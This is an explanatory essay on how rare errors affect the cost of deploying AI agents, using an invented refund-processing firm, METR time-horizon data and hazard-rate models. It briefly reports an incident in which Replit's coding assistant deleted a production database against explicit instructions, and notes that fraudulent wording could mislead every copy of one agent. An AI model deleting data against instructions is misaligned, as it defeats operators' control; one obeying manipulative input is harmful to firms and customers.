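# Rare errors and the economics of deploying nearly reliable AI agents

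## What a nearly reliable agent is and what its operator has to decide

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a file, rather than only producing text. Most agents today are large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) connected to software that runs part of what they write as commands. Firms deploy agents because they do routine work for a fraction of what a person would cost. Agents also make mistakes, mostly small but occasionally very expensive, and how often these mistakes happen determines whether the firm actually saves money. An agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks will fail about a thousand times in ten million.

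Definitions of "agent" vary. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents hosted at MIT, uses the term for systems that, to a significant degree, work with little human oversight, plan how to reach high-level goals, act directly on the world through tools, and cope with vague instructions. Acting matters most for reliability because a person usually has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong refund policy before any money moves, whereas an agent with access to the payment system has already moved it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

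### Steps, tasks, failures and harms

Suppose a firm lets an agent handle its refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, identifies the customer, finds the order, confirms the payment, checks the delivery record, looks up the refund policy, works out the amount, sends the money, updates the ledger and writes back to the customer. Each of these ten actions is a step, and the whole job is a task. The error rate per step differs from the error rate per task, so a buyer needs to know which one a vendor is quoting.

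A failure is a task done wrongly, and a harm is a failure that leaves someone worse off. If the agent misspells a street name in the ledger and nobody is ever worse off, that is a failure but not a harm. If the agent sends the money to a stranger, that is a harm because someone loses money. The harm rate is the share of tasks that end in harm.

Safety engineers calculate the risk of a harm by multiplying its frequency (how often it happens) by its severity (how large it is). *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses this formula. It goes with three questions that the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick posed in 1981: what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences? When severity is measured in money, the product is the expected loss, which is the harm rate multiplied by the average cost of a harm. A firm that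 faces several kinds of harm adds up the expected losses from each kind.

### An invented example: the refund agent

The refund firm and all the figures that follow are invented, but the figures make the trade-offs concrete. The firm is the agent's operator, which means it runs the agent for its own business. Another company, the developer, built the agent.

The firm handles 1,000,000 refund cases a month, each taking ten steps. The agent costs $0.40 a case, and a person costs $4.00. In 1% of cases the agent makes an ordinary error, such as refunding the wrong amount, which costs $30. In 1 case in 100,000 it causes a severe harm, perhaps exposing a customer's bank details or paying a large sum to a fraudster, which costs $50,000. A person makes an ordinary error, which also costs $30, in 2% of cases and causes a severe harm, also costing $50,000, in 1 case in 1,000,000.

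| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per case | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| Ordinary errors per month | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of ordinary errors per case | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Severe harms per month | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of severe harms per case | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Total cost per case | $1.20 | $4.65 |

The agent's severe harms are a thousand times rarer than its ordinary errors, but they cost the firm more in total because each one costs about 1,667 times as much. A severe harm occurs in one case in 100,000 and costs $50,000, an average of $0.50 a case. An ordinary error occurs in 1% of cases and costs $30, an average of $0.30 a case. The two would cost the same if severe harms fell to about one case in 167,000.

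The agent makes ordinary errors half as often as the staff but causes severe harms ten times as often. It is still much cheaper overall, saving $3.45 a case, or $3.45 million a month. But that saving depends on the severe harm rate of 1 in 100,000, which is the hardest number in the table to estimate, and on an average cost of $50,000 per severe harm, which a single disaster could invalidate.

### Nines, and what each one costs

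Engineers often state reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, 99.99% is four, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. For rates in between, the number of nines is the negative base-ten logarithm of the failure rate, so the staff's 98% is about 1.7 nines. The count means little unless the type of failure is specified. The refund agent has two nines for ordinary errors and five for severe harms, while the staff have six for severe harms.

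Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, "Every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his roughly five years there, or about two years per nine.

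Taken literally, the remark means that each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same amount of work. Moving from one nine to two removes 90,000 failures from a million tasks, while moving from five nines to six removes nine, so avoiding each failure takes ten thousand times as much work in the second move. On this reading, steady effort makes failures fall exponentially, which is encouraging, and no nine is harder than the one before it. But if a firm needs five nines, a product that succeeds nine times in ten in a demonstration is far from finished, with four-fifths of the work still to come.

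The claim is about work rather than calendar time, so a larger team might add nines faster. It is also one engineer's recollection of one project, and Karpathy said he was unsure how many nines his team had covered. He expects the pattern to apply in jobs where a failure has serious consequences, such as driving and production software. Patel objected that language models already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build. Karpathy only partly agreed, because the models still make mistakes and have many gaps.

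Patel also put the human driving record at about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and noted that a coding agent writes constantly, so it would reach its equivalent of seven years much sooner. The relevant quantity is exposure, the amount of activity over which harm can occur, whether measured in tasks, miles or hours. A clerk who closed fifty refund cases a day, 250 days a year, would need eighty years to get through a million. At the agent's rate of severe harm, that clerk would cause one about every eight years, and colleagues would probably think of them as careful. The refund firm's agent handles a million cases in a month and causes ten severe harms in that time.

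### Two kinds of tail

Karpathy attributed part of the slow progress to the many separate behaviours that turn up in real use and need patching one by one. This is usually called the long tail, meaning many kinds of failure that are each rare but together make up much of the remaining error. In refunds, it might include a customer who paid half by gift card, an order that two accounts share, or a return that crossed a border while the tax rate changed. Fixing any one of them barely lowers the total error rate, so the later nines are slow to reach even when no single fix is hard.

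Heavy-tailed losses, which are different despite the similar name, vary so much in size that a few events make up most of the total. In the example, the agent causes 10,010 harms a month, and ten of them, about 0.1%, account for $500,000 of the $800,000 lost.

An agent can have a long tail of failures without heavy-tailed losses, for instance if it misreads a thousand odd kinds of request and each misreading costs $30. It can also have heavy-tailed losses from one well-known bug, such as paying the wrong account, which usually costs $20 but occasionally costs a very large sum. Engineers shorten a long tail by finding and fixing more kinds of failure, whereas a cap on the size of any single refund limits heavy losses even from bugs that nobody has found yet.

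The flat $50,000 is a simplification. Real severe harms would range from a few thousand dollars to, conceivably, many millions, so the average would depend heavily on events the firm has never seen.

### How safety engineers set their targets

Industries whose failures can kill people have long had explicit reliability targets, which can be much stricter than the agent's five nines. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets lower permitted probabilities for failures with worse effects. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, may occur at most about once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" one, which involves two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft,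 may occur at most about once in a billion hours.

The limit of one failure per billion flight hours dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed one catastrophic system failure of any kind per 10 million hours. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred such failure conditions and allowed each one occurrence per billion hours. The figure limits each failure condition, not the whole aircraft, and the FAA adds that it isn't an accident-rate goal. Even when a design meets the limit, no single failure, however unlikely, may be sufficient to cause a catastrophe, which leads designers to add backups and keep systems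 separate.

Industrial control has a similar scale. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, the highest level, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously between once in 100 million hours and once in a billion. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by engineers at the train maker Alstom, translates this as one failure in 100,000 years, which matches the strict end of the range. It reports that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and that railways do not currently use AI where safety is at stake. The comparison is loose, since accuracy is measured per prediction and dangerous failures per hour, and many wrong predictions are harmless, but the gap is too wide for the difference in units to explain. SIL 4 is hard to reach even with conventional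 technology. Railway signalling depends on it, but some industries, according to Lundteigen, rule it out as unrealistic.

Units can also mislead in the other direction. For a safety function that has to act less than once a year, such as a typical emergency shutdown, engineers count failures per demand, and SIL 4 then means failing between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. The refund agent's severe-harm rate of 1 in 100,000 is at the strict edge of that band, but this does not put the agent in the highest grade of industrial safety, because the accident rate is the rate of demands times the chance of failure on each. A shutdown system with that chance of failure and one demand a year fails about once in 100,000 years. The agent handles a million demands a month, so it causes severe harm about once every three days.

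People do not come close to these targets either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that a plant operator responding to a hazard will typically fail to act correctly one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred, after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Engineers reach extreme reliability by layering independent protections, most of which are mediocre on their own. So a firm's agent doesn't have to be reliable enough alone, as long as the agent and the protections around it are reliable enough together.

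### The operator's decisions

The refund firm's choice to deploy involves several decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it. An insurer, regulator or customer judging the firm has to work through the same decisions, usually with less data.

1. How often does a whole task go wrong, given ten steps that can each go wrong and some chance of catching a mistake along the way?
2. What do those failures add up to over a million cases a month? The firm needs the average, but it also needs to know how bad a bad month gets, especially if failures are correlated, meaning that they share a cause such as one faulty model update and arrive together.
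3. How can the firm find out the severe-harm rate before customers do? A trial of 10,000 cases would probably contain no severe harm at all.
4. Should it wait for a better agent? One more nine against severe harms would cut their cost from $0.50 a case to $0.05, the same as for the staff, but each month of waiting forgoes $3.45 million on the example's figures.
5. Which cases should go to the agent alone, which should a person check, and which should stay with people?
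6. What limits should the firm place on the agent's actions, and what should make it switch the agent off?
7. Who pays for the harm that remains? The $50,000 may fall on the customer, the firm or the developer, depending on law and contract, and the firm may be able to pass some of its share to an insurer.

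## Working out a task's failure rate from its steps

The refund firm first needs to know how often a whole case goes wrong. The usual calculation assumes that every step fails with the same probability p, that one failed step ruins the task, and that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n steps succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

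Under this formula, if each of the ten steps in a refund case goes right 99% of the time, the whole case goes right 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90.4%. For the whole case to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed with probability 0.99^(1/10), about 99.9%. For the same success rate, a hundred-step task would need about 99.99% per step. When p is small, the task's failure rate is roughly n times p, so the refund agent's ordinary error rate of 1% a case corresponds to about one error per thousand steps, and its severe-harm rate of 1 in 100,000 cases to about one per million steps.

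Some steps are harder than others. Understanding an angry, ambiguous email is harder than looking up a refund policy. To find the task's failure rate, the firm can multiply the ten steps' success rates and subtract the result from one. If all the failure rates are small, it can add them to get an approximate answer.

When error rates are small, assuming that steps fail independently gives close to the highest possible failure rate for the whole task. If each of the ten steps goes wrong in 0.1% of cases, independence implies that 0.996% of cases fail. The rate would be 1% if no two errors ever fell in the same case, and only 0.1% if they always fell in the same cases. Clustered errors therefore mean fewer failed cases, provided that the firm measured the 0.1% in complete cases. If a vendor instead tested each step separately, the formula may be too optimistic, because a step that an agent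 gets right 99.9% of the time in isolation may go wrong more often as the ninth step of a long case. Much of the research on agents' failure rates bears on whether this happens.

### Time horizons

Few firms know their agents' error rates per step. An alternative is to run agents on whole tasks of different lengths and measure how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it should complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour.

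METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. An agent usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so statisticians call it log-logistic. The horizon for success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it.

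One of the measure's creators stresses in a METR note (2026) that a horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. The estimates are also rough. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon for software doesn't carry over to other work either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking through it, and a refund agent that works through an old back-office program might have a horizon much closer to those.

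### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in the next minute at any point in the task. This is the step formula applied to continuous time. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

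Under this model, the horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for success rate q. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of about 0.25 close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

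People in METR's data did not follow this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them under 1% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, which can also make success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

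Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the next simplest model in survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last before they fail). It gives P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall scale and the shape k controls how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises as the task goes on if k > 1, and falls if k < 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. λ was larger for newer AI models, but k barely changed.

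Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" because the hazard seemed to fall as a task went on. If so, agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the half-life model predicts. For a given 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is much shorter than the model predicts.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is 3,600 seconds × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 52 seconds. Under a Weibull curve, the ratio of logarithms, 0.0145, is raised to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6, this gives 0.00086 and a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds.

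| Curve through a one-hour 50% horizon | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are hard to tell apart between fifteen minutes and four hours, but their 99% horizons in the table differ by a factor of twelve. Ord reports that when Hamilton fitted both curves to real data, the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. He concludes that the data are not enough to choose between the curves and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

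When METR tested a range of curves on tasks held out of the fitting, the Weibull and the standard log-logistic did about equally well. Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these few failures have a large effect on the whole curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under fifteen minutes, its estimated 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. METR also tried capping the success rate at 99.5% to allow for random slips on easy tasks. With that cap, an agent has no 99.9% horizon, because its predicted success rate never gets that high, even on the shortest tasks.

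METR also cannot measure the 99% horizon with its existing tasks. The METR note estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% mislabelled or broken. If 2% of the tasks were unfair, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

The refund firm can work backwards from the 1% error rate in its plan to the 50% horizon its agent needs. A clerk who closes fifty cases in an eight-hour day spends about ten minutes on each. To succeed on 99% of ten-minute tasks, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 11.5 hours if its hazard is constant, 16.5 hours on a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, and about 193 hours, or nearly five working weeks, on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. A 50% horizon of 20 hours would be enough in the first two cases but not the third, so a vendor who advertises that figure has told the firm very little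 about whether the agent can meet its target.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of this length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A shorter refund procedure might therefore save a clerk a lot of time but barely improve the agent's success rate.

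### Why the curve can't show what happens inside a task

Ord's change of mind is based on comparing an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, this comparison can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure in each minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. On ten-minute tasks the agent succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half and 35% on the hard half, an average of 63%. The average is 47% on twenty-minute tasks and 39% on thirty-minute tasks. These averages imply that 37% of runs fail in the first ten minutes, 25% of the remaining runs fail in the next ten, and 17% of those still remaining fail in the ten after that. The agent's chance of failure per minute stays the same on any given task, but the average failure rate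 falls because hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving mostly easy ones.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can always arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty but share the same underlying Weibull shape, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any shape k of at least β. A fitted Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is likewise compatible with any within-task shape of at least 0.6, including 1 (constant hazard) and 2 (steeply rising hazard). Better data on the same curve could not distinguish these cases, because they all produce exactly the same curve.

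Variation in difficulty matters for the firm's estimate too, although researchers disagree about how much. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because a few very hard tasks pull the average success rate down sharply. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve pools all tasks of a given length and so already reflects most of this spread. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

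### Running the same task more than once

Repeated attempts at the same task help to show whether an agent failed because the task is hard or because of bad luck. The standard measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. (Here k is the number of attempts, not the Weibull shape.) If every task had the same success rate p and the attempts were independent, pass^k would be p^k.

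In practice, an AI agent's chance of succeeding on every one of several attempts at a task is much higher than it would be if all tasks were equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail customer service, where OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight on about 2% of tasks. It did so on 25%, because it was reliably good at some tasks and bad at others. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of an AI's attempts at a given task had the same result, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

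An agent that fails consistently on identifiable kinds of case is easier for a refund firm to manage than one that fails at random, but retrying its failed cases helps less than the single-attempt success rate suggests.

Zhao showed that repeated runs also carry information about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on an equally tricky two-hour task, because both require two hours of work to go right. If the hazard rises, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the two short runs are easier. With a shape of 2, they are as hard as a single run of about 1.4 hours. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard falls, and they are as hard as a single run of about 3.2 hours. The shape can therefore be worked out by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two, but not from the first curve alone.

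Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's results, covering 20 models in one and 33 in the other, and found no clear evidence in any analysis that the hazard falls. The hazard showed signs of rising for all five of the strongest models in the older release and, under the main analysis, for nine of the ten strongest in the newer one. But when Zhao limited the newer release to tasks with measured rather than estimated human completion times, none of the ten showed a clear rise.

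### Do early steps get harder in longer tasks?

Even this method assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. If agents find the first steps harder when more steps follow, success falls faster with length, and the hazard will seem to rise within a task even if it is constant. Zhao proved that one usually cannot detect this error from results that record only whether each run succeeded, because whenever success falls with length, some model satisfies the assumption and fits those results perfectly.

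Zhao tested the assumption directly in four preregistered experiments, with the analysis plan fixed before the data came in. The experiments used two fairly small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each task gave the model a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At every step, the model multiplied the current value by the next number in the first list and added the next number in the second. Each 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare accuracy on the same steps at both lengths. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each one eight times at each length.

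In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there and in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on identical arithmetic. Later tests with Qwen found drops of 9.5 to 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. In one of the Qwen tests, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

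Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (short chunks of text). Longer lists also accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, its error rate returned to the short-task level. A firm could split long jobs in the same way, but it would first need a way to check the intermediate results.

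The experiments used arithmetic puzzles without any tools, and small models may have more trouble with long lists than the best models do. The results still show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, so researchers can't take it for granted when they use METR's data to study what happens inside a task. They also confirm the worry about step rates that a vendor measures in isolation.

### Studies that count errors step by step

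Khanal and colleagues looked for a rising hazard in agents that use tools. They ran ten open-weight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to the very large Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. With three attempts at each task and two agent designs, they had 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person under five minutes to 50.5% on tasks that take half an hour to two hours.

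Researchers concluded that reliability falls faster than the step formula predicts, because Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. If a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks. Their only other example was a small model, Mistral Nemo, which succeeded on 12.1% of medium-length tasks, where the formula predicted 28.6%.

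The rest of their results don't support the conclusion. Under the same fourfold rule, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better than predicted on long tasks. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 84.8% against a predicted 74.5%, and Mistral Small on 62.6% against about 30%. Average success was also slightly higher on tasks of two hours or more (52.1%) than on tasks of half an hour to two hours. The fourfold rule is itself a guess, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps it has. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. When the researchers gave partial credit for finished subtasks, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document scores barely changed (0.74 to 0.71).

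One of their findings fits Zhao's experiments well. DeepSeek V3 failed before finishing the first subtask in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, and GLM-4.5 Air did so in 1% and 25%. Failures this early suggest that longer tasks are harder from the start, although the researchers take the increase as a sign that one error leads to another.

Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps more tightly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, which covers 10,664 runs by nine older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The models did four kinds of synthetic task, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the step formula with a constant error rate fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to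 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a sign that the chance of error at each step rises during a run.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Mittal also reports that the first error tends to come about a third of the way through a run, and that agents rarely recover from it. If the later averages include steps taken after a first error, they would fall even with a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of a first error at each step among runs that have not yet failed.

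The clearest sign of a rising hazard comes from Mittal's one task with real tool use, in which the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time on chains of four links, 67% of the time on eight, and 27% on sixteen. A constant hazard that gave 67% at eight links would give about 82% at four and 45% at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87% at eight links to 13% at sixteen, where a firm extrapolating at a constant hazard would have expected about 76%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the task is artificial, so the exact numbers probably won't hold for the agents a firm would buy now, but drops this steep are a good reason to test an agent on tasks as long as those it will be given.

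Mittal's results also complicate the advice to keep inputs short, because trimming the agent's record of its earlier work made success fall faster with task length. The extra input in Zhao's experiments was task material that the model didn't need yet, while Mittal removed working notes that the agent still relied on. A refund agent can probably look up an order without the full policy manual, but it needs its record of which customer it identified.

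### When only a few steps matter

The step formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail. Language models can write many coherent pages, though people have long used a version of this formula to argue that they can't produce long, correct text: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a hundred tokens are all correct only 37% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain the models' success with two error rates. A small share of tokens, about 5–10% in the work they review, depends on distant context and carries most of the risk of error. The rest follow from nearby text, and models rarely get them wrong. If k of n tokens are these riskier "key" tokens, the chance that everything is right is about (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens.

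If the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, reliability falls much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If the number stops growing, reliability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues draw on findings from other papers and have not fitted the formula to data of their own. They write about tokens in text, and an agent's steps may behave differently because a model can't undo a payment the way it can rephrase a clumsy sentence.

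Suppose three of the ten steps in the refund case are risky: identifying the customer, working out the amount and sending the money. If each of these goes wrong in 0.3% of cases and each of the other seven in 0.01%, the case fails about 0.97% of the time, almost the same as with ten steps at 0.1%. But halving the error rate on the three risky steps lowers the failure rate to about 0.52%, while halving it on the other seven lowers it only to about 0.93%. The firm would do better to test those three steps thoroughly than to test all ten equally.

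The simple formula also fails when agents correct their own errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, it performs like an agent with 99.9% reliability per step, and its ten-step cases succeed 99% of the time instead of 90%. It is unclear how often agents do this. Mittal's models rarely recovered, but they were mostly small or old. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons partly to newer models adapting better to their mistakes. In a refund case, the agent can correct a wrong amount only before the eighth step, when it sends the money. After that, it may need the customer's help to get the money back.

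## Adding up harm across millions of tasks

The refund firm's figure of ten severe harms a month is an average, equal to the harm rate times the exposure. The firm can't tell from the average alone how likely a month with no severe harms is, or how bad a month can get. If harms occur independently across cases at rate r, the chance of at least one in N cases is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−rN) when r is small.

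| Cases handled | Expected severe harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, more than a third of batches of 100,000 cases would contain no harms, and others would contain two or three.

When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events as e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected count. With λ = 10, the firm would have between 4 and 17 severe harms in about 39 months out of 40. The chance of a month with none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, which works out to one such month every 1,800 years on average. A manager who sees 8 severe harms one month and 14 the next has learned very little, because luck alone often produces a gap that size.

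The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so larger counts vary less relative to their size. The firm's monthly count of ordinary errors would usually stay within 200 of its 10,000 average, which keeps the cost of those errors within about $6,000 of $300,000. The monthly cost of severe harms, at $50,000 each, would usually range from $200,000 to $850,000.

### When one fault causes a hundred harms

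Now suppose that all the severe harms come from faulty updates. Each month there is a one-in-ten chance of a faulty update, which causes 100 severe harms before somebody withdraws it. The average is still 10 severe harms a month and the expected loss is still $0.50 a case, but on average nine months in ten have no severe harms and the other costs $5 million. The standard deviation of the monthly count rises from about 3 to 30.

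About 28% of years would then have no severe harm, and 34% would have two or more faulty updates, costing at least $10 million. In a month without a faulty update, the agent saves the firm $3.95 million compared with its staff. In a month with one, it costs $1.05 million more than the staff. The average monthly saving is still $3.45 million, so the agent pays for itself if the firm can find $5 million at short notice. The bigger danger is that the firm underestimates the risk, because it has a better than even chance of going six months without a faulty update, after which the agent looks as if it never causes severe harm.

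Growth doesn't smooth out losses from faulty updates. A firm that doubles its volume has as many bad months as before, with twice as many harms in each. If harms were independent, its monthly count would vary less relative to the average as volume grew.

### Why copies of one model fail together

If each clerk handled fifty cases a day, the firm would need 960 clerks to do the agent's work. A clerk who misreads the gift-card policy affects about one case in a thousand, and other clerks may well read it correctly. Every copy of the agent runs the same model with the same instructions and tools, so a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a single malicious prompt or odd case can make all the agents built on one base model fail. Their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability.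 A fraudster who finds wording that gets money out of the refund agent can reuse it until somebody notices.

Staff errors aren't fully independent, since a badly written memo can mislead all 960 clerks at once. They may become less independent when staff work with AI. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, argues that employees who defer to an AI even when it is wrong make the same mistakes at the same time. AI could then improve the average decision and still make extreme losses more likely.

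Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding agent worse in March and April 2026. One reduced how much the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but a bug cleared it on every turn after that, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to write more briefly, and a later test showed a 3% drop in performance.

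The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Each change reached a different share of users at a different time, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Users got worse results and lost time, not $50,000 each, but a refund agent with the same bug could forget halfway through a case why it had refused a payment.

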